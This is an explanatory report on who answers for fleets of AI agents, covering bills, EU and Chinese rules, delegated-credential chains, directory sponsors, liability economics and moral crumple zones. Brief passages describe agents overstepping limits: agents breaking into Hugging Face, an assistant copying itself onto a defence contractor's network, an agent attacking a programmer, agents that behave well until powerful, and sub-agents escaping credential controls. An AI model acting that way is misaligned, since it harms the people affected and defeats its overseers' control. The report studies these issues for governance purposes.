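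The bill's supporters include GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, and Infoblox, which sells software for managing them. Infoblox's chief legal officer praised the bill for promoting standards built on the domain name system. Both companies have a commercial interest in such standards, although using existing infrastructure may also be the cheapest way to identify agents.

### Liability for reckless deployment

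Senator Josh Hawley's plan comes closer to making the person who starts an agent liable. On 29 September he said he would introduce a bill to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also wanted the law to state clearly that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

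A user could be the billing manager or her employer, so even this plan might not apply to her. If it did, recklessness would be a fairly lenient standard, because it usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and carelessness alone would not be enough. If none of her agents had ever misread a tariff, the manager was probably careless to let the letters go out unread, but not reckless. If the same error had happened the week before, her defence would be much weaker.

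At a Senate hearing the next day, the law professor Paul Ohm argued that courts could already hold companies accountable under state tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs. Hacking laws may be harder to use because they can require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind. Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would remove the need to find a careless individual.

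### The EU's duty to assign oversight

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. The system's design must allow its overseers to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.

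These requirements resemble the knowledge and power that a human-of-record would need. But the Act doesn't require the organisation to publish the overseers' names or to choose just one person, and it doesn't limit how many systems each person oversees. A deployer that neglects the duty, usually a company, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. The employer may decide to dismiss an overseer who pays no attention.

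For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a watchlist, the Act normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule sets the number of people per decision, whereas the pharmacy rules set the number of workers per pharmacist. If it had applied to the 90 final demands, they could not have been processed overnight without night staff.

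The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for many systems and to 2 August 2028 for others, mainly AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Ordinary billing work would probably not count as high-risk.

### Data protection officers in China and Europe

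China's 2023 rules on generative AI place their main duties on the companies that provide the service. Its Personal Information Protection Law (2021) is closer to a named-person regime, although it covers personal data, not agents. Organisations that handle enough personal data must appoint a protection officer, publish the officer's contact details and give the officer's name to the regulator. For serious violations, the regulator can also fine the people directly responsible up to 1 million yuan and bar them from senior posts. The protection officer is not necessarily one of those people.

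European data protection law also requires many organisations to appoint an officer, but it emphasises the officer's independence over punishment. An employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. This is a useful precedent for Schiavi's interrupt authority, although the officer advises and monitors and normally has no power to switch anything off.

### The proposals compared

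The table compares the proposals that deal with AI systems. "Blank" means that the sponsor's or author's description of the proposal includes no provision on the point. The entries for the AI AGENT Act refer to the June draft.

| Proposal | Unit named | Person or firm | Powers | Sanction | Limit on agents per person | Rule for spawned agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schiavi's human-of-record** | An agent's authority envelope | A publicly named person | Can pause or disable the agent without penalty | Blank | Blank | Blank |
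| ***API Liability Framework*** | Each automated action | A designated person, who may be a developer, operator or executive | Blank | Legal liability of an unspecified kind | Blank | No separate rule, but every action must lead to a person |
| **Singapore's framework** | Each agent's identity | A user, department or supervising agent; the organisation stays legally accountable | Can limit permissions and approve important actions | None of its own | Blank | Authority is non-transferable by default |
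| **AI AGENT Act** | The registered provider of a consumer agent | Usually a firm, but also an individual who runs her own agent | The user can revoke the agent's authority | FTC fines and removal from the register | Blank | The user must agree before authority passes to another entity's agent |
| **Stop Rogue AI Act** | Each agent in an inventory | A verified builder and operator, which may be firms | The organisation can deny or revoke access | Blank | Blank | No separate rule, but the inventory covers every agent |
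| **Hawley's planned bill** | A reckless design or deployment | An AI firm or a user | Blank | Liability, with criminal penalties for hacking | Blank | Blank |
| **EU AI Act** | Each high-risk system | Competent people oversee it, but the deployer is liable | Overseers can disregard the output or stop the system | Fines on the deployer | Blank | Blank |

None of the proposals limits how many agents one person may answer for. A legislature could set a limit without strong evidence for any particular number, as pharmacy boards do when they limit how many technicians a pharmacist may supervise. It would have to decide whether to count agents started by other agents. The billing manager could comply with a limit of ten if it covered only the agents she started herself. A limit that also covered all their descendants would work only if the software blocked new agents once the total reached the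 maximum.

A limit on the number of agents would also treat a fleet that resets passwords the same as one that sends final demands. It might be better to limit irreversible actions that nobody has reviewed. For example, the supplier could let all 300 agents correct bills but hold every final demand after the first ten until someone had read those ten. The software would have to keep one count for the whole fleet, which it could do only if every spawned agent remained linked to the manager who had started the original ten agents.

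## Tracing an agent started by another agent back to a person

A rule of one accountable human per agent also needs this link between a spawned agent and a person, and an agreed way to count agents.

### What counts as one agent

The billing manager used one AI model and wrote ten instructions, and by morning 310 agents had run. One, ten and 310 are all reasonable answers to the question of how many agents she had.

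*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts each instance of a model as a separate agent. An instance is a model set up for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. It is like a running program. If you open a calculator twice, the computer gives each copy its own number. Ten parallel sessions are therefore ten agents, even if one person started them all from the same model. Counting models would not help to name anyone, because thousands of unrelated people may be using the same one.

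Restarts are harder to count because it can be unclear whether the restarted agent is a new one. Suppose a regional agent crashes overnight and a colleague on shift starts a replacement from its saved notes. The colleague is the human-of-record if the replacement counts as a new agent, but the manager still is if it counts as the old agent continuing its work. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare such cases to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced during its voyages. An agent can gradually acquire a newer model, different instructions and new memories, with no agreed point at which it becomes a different agent.

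In the main example, a household assistant makes 17 copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and consults models from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say whether the 17 copies were one agent or 17.

A regulator investigating a wrongful final demand needs a label on the letter that leads to a person. The label works equally well for one agent or 310, so she does not have to settle how many there were. The count matters only for rules that depend on it, such as one human per agent or ten agents per human.

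### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI system's action and a human "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means identifying the agent itself, as something with stable and coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalise it directly. They argue, without assuming that AI systems are conscious, that an agent pursuing a goal will change its behaviour if a penalty makes the goal harder to reach.

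The penalty has to fall on the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and a court always blames Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna can take the punishment while Betty keeps the money. The court should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one agent in the second. It is difficult to know which case applies to copies of an AI model.

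Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is necessary but not enough. The responsible human may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful owner whom a court can easily reach cannot predict everything an agent will do, and watching every decision would cost more than the agent saves. They point out that when a shop worker commits murder, legal action is not limited to suing the shop.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The AI system in charge would use a secret digital key to issue limited passes to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with a valid pass would legally be the A-corp's action. A public registry would record the owners and let a bank check each pass. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that deal with the public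 to register.

Thick identity is then supposed to develop without anyone working out an agent's goals. Every agent needs money and computing power, so the agent holding the key has a reason to share control only with agents whose goals match its own. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money and close.

One objection to the A-corp scheme is that it treats software as if it had human desires. Arbel and colleagues reply that the scheme relies only on how agents behave. Another objection is that A-corps could take over much of the economy, and Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax and regulate them. They also consider an agent that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious harm, and argue that an A-corp's assets would at least be visible and a court could seize them. This reply is weaker, because seizing assets after a catastrophe does not undo it, and the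 threat of a later judgment would do little to deter an agent that expects to succeed.

The A-corp would also change which person is named, because the registry would show the billing fleet's owners, and the manager would probably not be one of them. The owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, though courts could hold them liable for more if they had underfunded the company or used it for fraud. Misreading the tariff was a mistake rather than the pursuit of a private goal, so a penalty would help only if it led the agent in charge to check the other agents' work more carefully.

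### From a login to a chain of passes

Thin identity is mostly an engineering problem. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for checking who a person is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. A car's number plate works similarly. Passers-by cannot read the driver's name from it, but the authorities can look up the registered keeper.

The agent also needs its own ID, which could link it to any agents it creates. Existing login systems often do not make this link. An OAuth token, the kind of digital pass that lets an app read your calendar without knowing your password, cannot link a sub-agent to its parent or track an agent across services.

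A delegated credential is a pass that does carry this link. In the design proposed in *Bounded Agents* (2026), the chain starts with a human, p₀, and each later member receives its authority from the one before. The permissions S of member i are

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

An agent gets only the permissions that its parent has and its own role allows. The surrounding software determines these permissions, so the agent cannot give itself more.

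An AI model may still choose which permissions to pass on, and it may choose badly. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, explains that a cryptographic signature can stop the recipient from adding to them. As a further check, *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests requiring an outside verifier to approve the transfer when an agent can do a task but is a poor judge of who else can.

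The pass should expire when the job is due to end, and the company should be able to revoke it sooner. Revocation is more complicated when two fleets share an agent. One system in the survey cancels a single link and lets the agent continue as long as another valid authorisation supports it. The agent may therefore keep running legitimately for someone else after a manager withdraws her permission.

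These designs are new. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that several proposals agree on preserving the chain, narrowing permissions at each step and keeping evidence for an audit, but it describes this agreement as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

### One final demand, four generations

Suppose the batch agent that misread the tariff had started a letter-writing agent, which had then started another agent to send the letters.

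| Generation | Who or what | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Billing manager | Read accounts, correct bills, issue refunds and send letters in all ten regions |
| **1** | Northern region agent | Read accounts, correct bills and send letters in the north |
| **2** | Batch agent 17 | The same, for one batch of accounts |
| **3** | Letter-writing agent | Write and send letters to 90 households in the batch |
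| **4** | Sending agent | Send those 90 letters before 6 a.m. |

An investigator who has one of the letters begins at the bottom of the table. The sending agent stopped hours ago, but the letter system kept a copy of its pass. The pass lists the letter-writing agent, batch agent 17, the northern region agent and finally the manager. Tracing the letter to the manager takes seconds and doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

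All the passes were valid, and each allowed less than the one above it. They did not prevent the mistake because sending letters was part of the job. The chain also doesn't show where the mistake occurred, so the investigator needs the log of what batch agent 17 read and how it interpreted the tariff.

In *Bounded Agents*, the chain also carries a budget that limits things such as irreversible effects, computing cost and the number of generations. Agents cannot raise these limits. If the manager had allowed ten final demands before a review, the sending agent would have had to stop after ten.

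When 300 agents share one limit, they can exceed it if several check the total at once. If the limit is ten letters and nine have gone out, 20 agents checking at the same moment will each find that they may send the tenth. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol for proving who may act for an organisation. The protocol prevents this problem by reserving part of the shared limit before issuing a single-use pass.

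### A sponsor in the company directory

Some companies already record a responsible person for each agent. Microsoft Entra is a directory that organisations use to manage the accounts and permissions of their staff and software. Microsoft requires each agent identity in Entra to have at least one "sponsor", who is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs the agent. An agent may also have an "owner", who manages its technical settings.

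The sponsor can disable the agent but cannot turn it back on, according to Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. This gives her part of the interrupt authority that Schiavi wanted, but not the protection he wanted against being penalised for using it.

An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's rights. With that many people accountable, each could easily assume that someone else was watching the agent.

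If a person creates an agent through an application and names nobody else, she normally becomes its sponsor. If software creates the agent without a user, the software must name a sponsor. This requirement ensures that the record contains a name, but not that the named person has agreed to the job.

Companies can create many agents from one template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. Under one setting, agents automatically gain any permission that the company later adds to the blueprint, so an agent could end up with more permissions than it had when its sponsor accepted accountability for it. Microsoft recommends starting with a fixed list of essential permissions instead. In an emergency, a company can block every agent made from a blueprint by disabling the blueprint.

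Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a sponsor leaves their company. The overview says that the sponsor's manager automatically takes over. A more detailed page describes the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to the company's procedure for departing staff. The task works only if the company's Microsoft directory lists the sponsor's manager.

Simform, a software consultancy that sells help with such systems, describes a hypothetical finance manager who builds an agent in March and resigns in September. If nobody has set up the transfer of sponsorship, or the directory does not list her manager, the agent keeps running with a former employee as its sponsor.

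Even when a transfer succeeds, the person who takes over an agent may not know it. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that, without notifications, agents pass to the sponsor's manager and "no human actively knows they are now responsible". A California pharmacy could not replace its pharmacist-in-charge this quietly, because the state board has to approve the successor.

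Microsoft has been testing a policy that would catch some abandoned agents. It notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455 (Daily.Entra.News, *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*). The policy would miss the finance manager's agent if that agent ran every night. Another feature in testing, which prompts people to reconfirm agents periodically, would be more likely to find it.

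### Where the link breaks

The most common break in the trail back to a person is a shared credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a sub-agent whose credential identifies the software it runs on but not the user. If all 310 billing agents used one account called "billing service", the letter system could verify that the account was genuine but not which agent had used it. If another manager had also run a fleet on that account that night, the letters could have come from either fleet.

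The link can also break when an agent deals with another company. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, examined visits by AI agents to its customers' websites. Stojan (2026) reports in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* that 97.7 percent of the sessions Arkose classified as legitimate carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose benefits from making this problem look large, but even if the true figure were much lower, websites would be unable to trace many agents.

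New payment systems may help. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a customer authorises a purchase through a signed document tied to the contents of that transaction, so the shop can confirm that someone approved it. If the electricity supplier's agent passed its letters to a printing company's agent, the two firms would need a similar signed authorisation for letters, and each would still have to keep records of its own part of the chain.

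Agents may also outlast the people responsible for them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that dormant agents can keep their passwords and access to company systems. Passes that expire would deal with most of these agents.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and causes harm years after its owner has died. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach and sell it to pay a claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or shut down its software, but only if somebody could find the server.

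Agents with no owner remain a hypothetical problem. According to Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, nobody has documented an agent that set itself up independently with its own money and server. Lopez runs an institute that promotes legal frameworks for such agents, so he has no obvious reason to play them down. The roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face break-in belonged to OpenAI, and California knew whom to sue. For now, a directory that lists a former employee as an agent's owner is a much more common problem.

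### Three rules for spawned agents

The simplest rule is that the person responsible for an agent is also responsible for every agent descended from it. Every agent then has a responsible person, and the billing manager cannot escape responsibility by letting her agents start others. But the number of agents she answers for can grow enormously without any further decision by her. If each of her ten agents started 30 more, and this continued to the fourth generation, she would answer for 279,310 agents. Unless she could limit that growth, she could well become a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures she had little power to prevent.

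A stricter rule would require a named human to accept each new agent, with the chance to refuse that the billing manager never had with the 300. But even at one minute per agent, accepting those 300 would take five hours, and someone would have to be available to do it when the agents were created. A third generation of 9,000 would take 150 hours. Companies would be tempted to let software fill in the names, as Microsoft's directory allows, and each agent would then have a named person on record but no added supervision.

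It could also fill the directory. Simform gives Entra's usual limit as 300,000 records for an organisation with a verified web domain, and the organisation can use 95 percent of them. A fleet that added 9,310 agents every night would use those up in about a month if nobody deleted the old ones.

The remaining option is to cap spawning. The cap would have to cover the total number of agents as well as the number of generations, because with 30 new agents per parent, two generations allow 310 agents in total and three allow 9,310. Some work would be slower or go unfinished, including work that would have been harmless. An agent might also do all 30 batches itself in one long session, which would satisfy the cap without making the letters any safer.

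Caps and inherited responsibility both depend on agents using the approved system to start other agents. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a sub-agent created outside their proposed system would have no delegated credential, so the limits on its permissions would not bind it. Organisations using the system would refuse to deal with such a sub-agent, but others might not.

The best arrangement is probably for the manager to answer for every descendant of her ten agents, with the software limiting how many descendants there can be and how many irreversible actions they can take. She would choose both limits. When work passed to another department or company, she could no longer stop it herself, so naming a second responsible person would be worth the delay. The draft AI AGENT Act makes a similar distinction for consumer agents.

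### Who authorised it and who could have prevented it

Even a perfect chain proves only that the manager authorised the work that led to the letters, not that she understood what she was authorising. Blycha and colleagues' system would record an approval and attribute it to the person who gave it, even if that person had read nothing, much as the law treats a signature on an unread contract.

Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that when an agent combines software from several owners and makes its own choices, there may be no traceable causal connection between a decision and any particular human. He still gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility. A chain of passes can record permission even when the cause of a decision is unclear, but an investigator should not treat the name at the top of the chain as an explanation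 for the decision.

Several people might have prevented the 90 letters. The manager could have held them for review, and whoever maintained the tariff database could have removed the discontinued tariff or at least marked it clearly. The database maintainer gave no agent permission to do anything, so their name would not appear in the chain.

An investigator would have to find out what the batch agent read, who controlled that information and whether anyone had complained about it before. The Missouri board faced a similar task after the Hyatt collapse, because Gillum's seal could not show how his firm had missed the change to the rods.

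## The theory of holding one person liable for many agents

An investigator can identify the people who could have prevented the 90 letters only after the letters have been sent. The economic case for personal liability is that the threat of a penalty makes people more careful beforehand. With 300 agents, however, being careful may reduce the billing manager's risk of a penalty surprisingly little.

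### Why a fine on the company may not be enough

A company that must pay for all the harm its agents do already has a reason to prevent it. It can train its managers, check their work and dismiss the careless ones. The economists Polinsky and Shavell (1993) therefore asked in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* whether society gains anything by punishing employees as well.

Holding one person liable might help, because a fine on the company may never reach the person who could have taken care. Suppose the electricity supplier pays $1 million over wrongful demands. The shareholders bear the loss, while the manager who cleared the backlog on time may have collected her bonus and moved to another company. If she is still there, the worst the supplier can normally do is dismiss her. A regulator could also fine her or bar her from similar jobs elsewhere.

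The manager also knows things the directors do not, such as whether she tested her agents before leaving them to run. A personal penalty gives her a reason to act on what she knows.

### Harm that a person cannot pay for

Someone who cannot pay in full what a court orders is "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such people tend to take too little care. Under strict liability, this happens whenever their assets are worth less than the harm. Under negligence, it happens only when their assets are lower still, because they can avoid liability altogether by being careful.

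Suppose a manager has assets of $200,000 and her fleet has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Extra checking would reduce the chance to 1 percent, and she values the effort at $3,000. The checking is worthwhile for society, since it prevents $10,000 of harm on average. Under strict liability, it reduces her own expected loss only from $4,000 to $2,000, so she doesn't check. Under negligence, checking removes her entire $4,000 expected loss, so she does. If she had only $100,000, she wouldn't check under either rule.

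*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that this comparison reverses when care costs money instead of effort, so that strict liability produces more care than negligence. The billing manager can contribute mostly her own time and attention, so negligence is the better rule for her. A small company deciding whether to buy monitoring software might respond more to strict liability.

Prison is a possible penalty for people who cannot pay a fine. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), who studied penalties for environmental damage, consider it a second-best option when a person's assets limit what a fine can achieve, because it costs society much more. Few people would want to imprison a manager for an error such as a misread tariff.

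### Three hundred agents and one job

Now suppose the supplier keeps 300 agents running all year, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of committing a serious violation during the year. If any agent does, the manager loses her post and $100,000 in earnings.

With n agents and a risk p for each, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a manager loses her job if any of her 300 agents commits a violation, and each agent independently has a 1 percent chance of committing one in a given year. Her chance of losing her job that year is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If she halves each agent's risk, the average number of violations falls from 3 a year to 1.5, but her chance of losing her job falls only to 78 percent.

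The fleet manager's care has reduced her expected loss by about $17,300, or $58 per agent. A manager with only one agent would reduce her expected loss by $500 if she halved its risk. The fleet manager's incentive per agent is therefore about one-ninth as strong.

An all-or-nothing penalty also does little to stop a large fleet from growing. Adding another 300 agents at the original risk would raise the chance of a violation from 95.1 to 99.8 percent. Each new agent would add about $16 on average to the manager's expected loss, compared with $1,000 for her first agent.

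The manager would still benefit from extreme care. If she could reduce each agent's risk to 0.01 percent, her chance of losing her post would fall to 3 percent. The penalty therefore gives her good reason to make the fleet almost perfectly safe, but little reason to make it only somewhat safer.

### Other ways to set the penalty

Suppose each violation does $100,000 of harm, and halving one agent's risk costs $200 a year in checking. Checking the whole fleet would cost $60,000 and prevent $150,000 of harm, so someone should do it. The table shows how much the manager would save by checking the fleet under different penalties, assuming she pays for the checking and cares only about her average loss.

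| When the manager loses $100,000 | Expected loss without checking | Expected loss with checking | Saving | Saving per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Once, if there is any violation** | $95,100 | $77,800 | $17,300 | $58 |
| **Once, if there are three or more violations** | $57,800 | $19,100 | $38,700 | $129 |
| **For every violation** | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $500 |
| **For every violation, but she can pay only twice** | $175,300 | $122,000 | $53,300 | $178 |
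| **Once, if there is any violation and she did not check** | $95,100 | $0 | $95,100 | $317 |

Penalizing every violation restores the full $500 per agent. But few managers could pay an average of $300,000 a year, and if a manager's assets cover only two penalties, checking saves her less than the $60,000 it costs.

Punishing her only after a third violation more than doubles her incentive to be careful, compared with punishing her for the first. A fleet of this size will probably have at least one violation even if she is careful, but care gives her a good chance of avoiding a third. This more lenient rule would still not make $60,000 of checking worthwhile for her, and it would be hard to justify to the victims of the first two violations.

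The negligence test in the last row works much better. A careful manager keeps her post even if an agent goes wrong, so checking removes her whole expected loss. The UK's reasonable steps test should have this effect, provided the regulator can tell who was careful. If the regulator treats every violation as proof of carelessness, she faces the same incentives as in the first row.

A negligence rule also doesn't limit how many agents a manager runs once she has taken the required care. A regulator could address this by making the number of agents part of the test for negligence, so that a manager who starts more agents than she can oversee is considered careless.

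### Agents that fail together

These figures assume that the agents fail independently. Agents that share a model, instructions and tariff database often won't, and they may also copy one another's misconduct.

At the extreme, all 300 fail together or none does. If the chance that they all fail is 1 percent a year, the average is still three violations a year, but they come 300 at a time, about once a century. Halving the risk would still prevent an average of $150,000 of harm a year, but under the all-or-nothing penalty it would save the manager an average of only $500 a year. A penalty for every violation would total $30 million, and she could pay only a small fraction of it.

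Shared faults can also be cheaper to fix. Removing a discontinued tariff from the database once could protect the whole fleet. The manager would do this if it took $100 worth of effort, but if it took $5,000, the threat to her job would not be enough to make her do it.

Sometimes it isn't clear which agent committed the violation. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) points out that several agents' combined actions can cause harm without any single identifiable bad decision. For example, one agent might correct a household's bill while another sends a final demand based on the old balance. Each has done its task properly, but the household receives a false demand.

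### Caution, refusal and payment for taking the blame

The manager bears the penalty while her employer keeps most of the savings from using agents. Even if she could make the fleet very safe, she would gain little by accepting a 3 percent chance of losing her post. She might refuse to run the fleet or insist on reading every letter. Either choice would prevent some wrongful demands, but customers with genuine billing errors would wait longer for corrections.

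Careful people may be the first to turn the job down, because they understand the risk. That would leave it to people who underestimate the risk or have little to lose. West Virginia protects a pharmacist who gives the owner documented notice of a problem, and a similar protection might make the job more acceptable to careful candidates.

Alternatively, the supplier could pay someone to take the blame. An extra $95,100 a year would cover the average loss of a manager who did no additional checking. If nobody else were liable, the supplier would then be paying less than a third of the $300,000 of harm its fleet does each year. The manager would be on the register and face a real penalty, but would take no more care than before. A regulator can forbid companies to reimburse fines, but would struggle to stop them paying a high salary for a risky job.

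### The moral crumple zone

Personal liability also fails if the named person cannot affect what happens. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) examined how people in this position come to be blamed. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

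The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began with a clogged filter, and the plant's managers had ignored earlier problems with the filters. A valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers still blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

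In 2009, an Air France plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were more used to monitoring it than flying by hand. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Much of the American press coverage focused on the pilots.

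The operators and pilots made mistakes, but Elish objects that the public paid much less attention to the people who designed the controls, postponed the repairs or decided what the operators could see.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already traced them to the machine. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicised accident. A public register of humans-of-record would give journalists a name before anyone had investigated.

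Elish studied public blame rather than legal liability, but one of her examples ended in a criminal conviction. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off. The safety driver, who police said had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The billing manager is a moral crumple zone if people blame her for the misread tariff, since she could not see the error overnight, but not if they blame her for her decision to let final demands go out unread.

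### When responsibility drains away

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a related idea from the journal *Digital Society*, the "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost as work passes through the steps of an automated process. In the billing case, the manager, the IT department and the maintainer of the tariff database could each say that someone else took the decisive step.

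A cascade and a moral crumple zone can occur in the same case. If several people each feel a little responsible, they may all fail to take precautions. If harm follows, the public may put all the blame on the person named on the register.

Management advice doesn't fully resolve this problem. SmarterArticles reports that *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group recommend naming an accountable human for every decision, while also sharing responsibility with the developers and the company that deploys the agent. Dividing that responsibility sensibly takes much more work than naming a person.

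### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard are concerned about agents that nobody answers for. They propose sorting AI systems much as medieval English law sorted animals, according to how dangerous they are and whether an accountable person or organisation controls them. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes four classes:

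- A Pomeranian is a low-risk system with a clear owner, such as New York City's chatbot for businesses. The owner must correct its mistakes and compensate anyone harmed.
- A pit bull is dangerous but has a clear owner, such as a system that helps a hospital prioritise emergency patients. Its owner is liable and faces closer regulation.
- A fox is low-risk but has no clear owner, such as a freely available model that thousands of developers have copied and modified. The law mostly tolerates it, though a creator could be liable for malice or extreme carelessness.
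- A wolf is dangerous and nobody controls it or can be held responsible for it. Existing law might offer its victims no one to sue.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock accepts that a person who makes an agent is normally responsible for any agents that agent makes. But he expects some systems to have thousands of layers, with no way to connect cause and effect. He also worries about "set it and forget it" agents that keep running after their task has ended, which he compares to stray dogs. Websites could protect themselves by requiring a digital "dog collar" that identifies an agent's owner. A bank, for example, could refuse agents without one.

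Some of the examples fit the classes badly. Weinstock calls the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer a fox, but it had an owner, who had contacted the programmer anonymously. Farrar compares the wolves to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but those agents had a known owner. Weinstock and Farrar both confuse an agent that has escaped control with one that has no owner.

Traditional common law separates these questions more clearly. An essay published by the Future of Life Institute gives the example of a farmer whose pet wolf escapes and kills a neighbour's chickens. The farmer is strictly liable for the damage even though he has lost control of the wolf, and even if it has always been tame.

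The electricity supplier's fleet has an obvious owner, so it would be classed as a "Pomeranian" or a "pit bull", depending on how much damage a false demand can do. The Harvard proposal would make the supplier liable for the fleet, but it does not specify which employee, if any, should be on the register.

### Pressure for better controls

A good reply to the worry about moral crumple zones is that a human-of-record could have more say over her controls than pilots and plant operators, who mostly have to use the ones they are given. She could refuse to authorise any agents until her employer provided complete logs, sensible limits and a working stop button, and naming her in advance gives her a strong reason to ask for them.

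The 300-agent example supports this reply for controls that protect the whole fleet at once. Suppose a software rule that holds unusual letters for review costs $10,000 and halves every agent's risk. Even under the all-or-nothing penalty, the rule would save the manager $17,300, so it would be worth having even if she paid for it herself. Someone with one agent would save only $500. A personal penalty is therefore much better at getting this kind of control installed than at getting someone to read 300 separate logs.

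The reply holds only if the manager can safely refuse to sign. If the supplier can replace her with someone who signs without asking for anything, the threat of a penalty will not produce better controls.

### Agency law

Agency law covers people, such as estate agents, who act on behalf of another person or company, called the principal. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that a principal can be responsible for what an agent does within the scope of its authority. Authority can be actual, if the principal gave it, or apparent, if the principal's words or conduct led someone else to reasonably believe the agent had it. The supplier gave its billing agents access to the letter system, and a household would reasonably believe that a letter from the supplier was genuine.

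Under agency law, therefore, the supplier would usually be liable. The manager also acts on the supplier's behalf, and supervisors are not normally liable for a subordinate's wrongdoing just because they supervise. A legislature that wanted a human-of-record would have to create that person's duty separately.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify problems with AI agents. An AI agent may know things its user doesn't, have too much discretion, or fail to act loyally. A principal can offer a human agent incentives, monitor the work and go to court. Kolt doubts these remedies will work well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale people cannot match. He wants new technical and legal systems that make agents' activities visible and settle who is liable.

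Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* is more optimistic about agency law. It argues that nobody can design a complete set of rules in advance, so a new kind of court or arbitration body should adapt agency law case by case. This would base the rules on real problems, but companies would have to run their first fleets without knowing them.

Legal liability often depends on intent, which is awkward when software caused the harm. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024) that courts treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and hold the people and companies behind them to standards that do not depend on intent. A court could then ask whether the supplier had used its agents carefully, without working out what the batch agent meant to do.

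Scholars disagree about how much new law this requires. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common view that unpredictable AI makes existing tort law inadequate. *Acting with AI* (2026) predicts that courts will struggle with the long, branching and partly hidden chains of events that agents create. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes, but finds the questions harder when delegation turns into loss of control. The 90 letters are a fairly easy case for existing law, because a known company sent false demands to its own customers.

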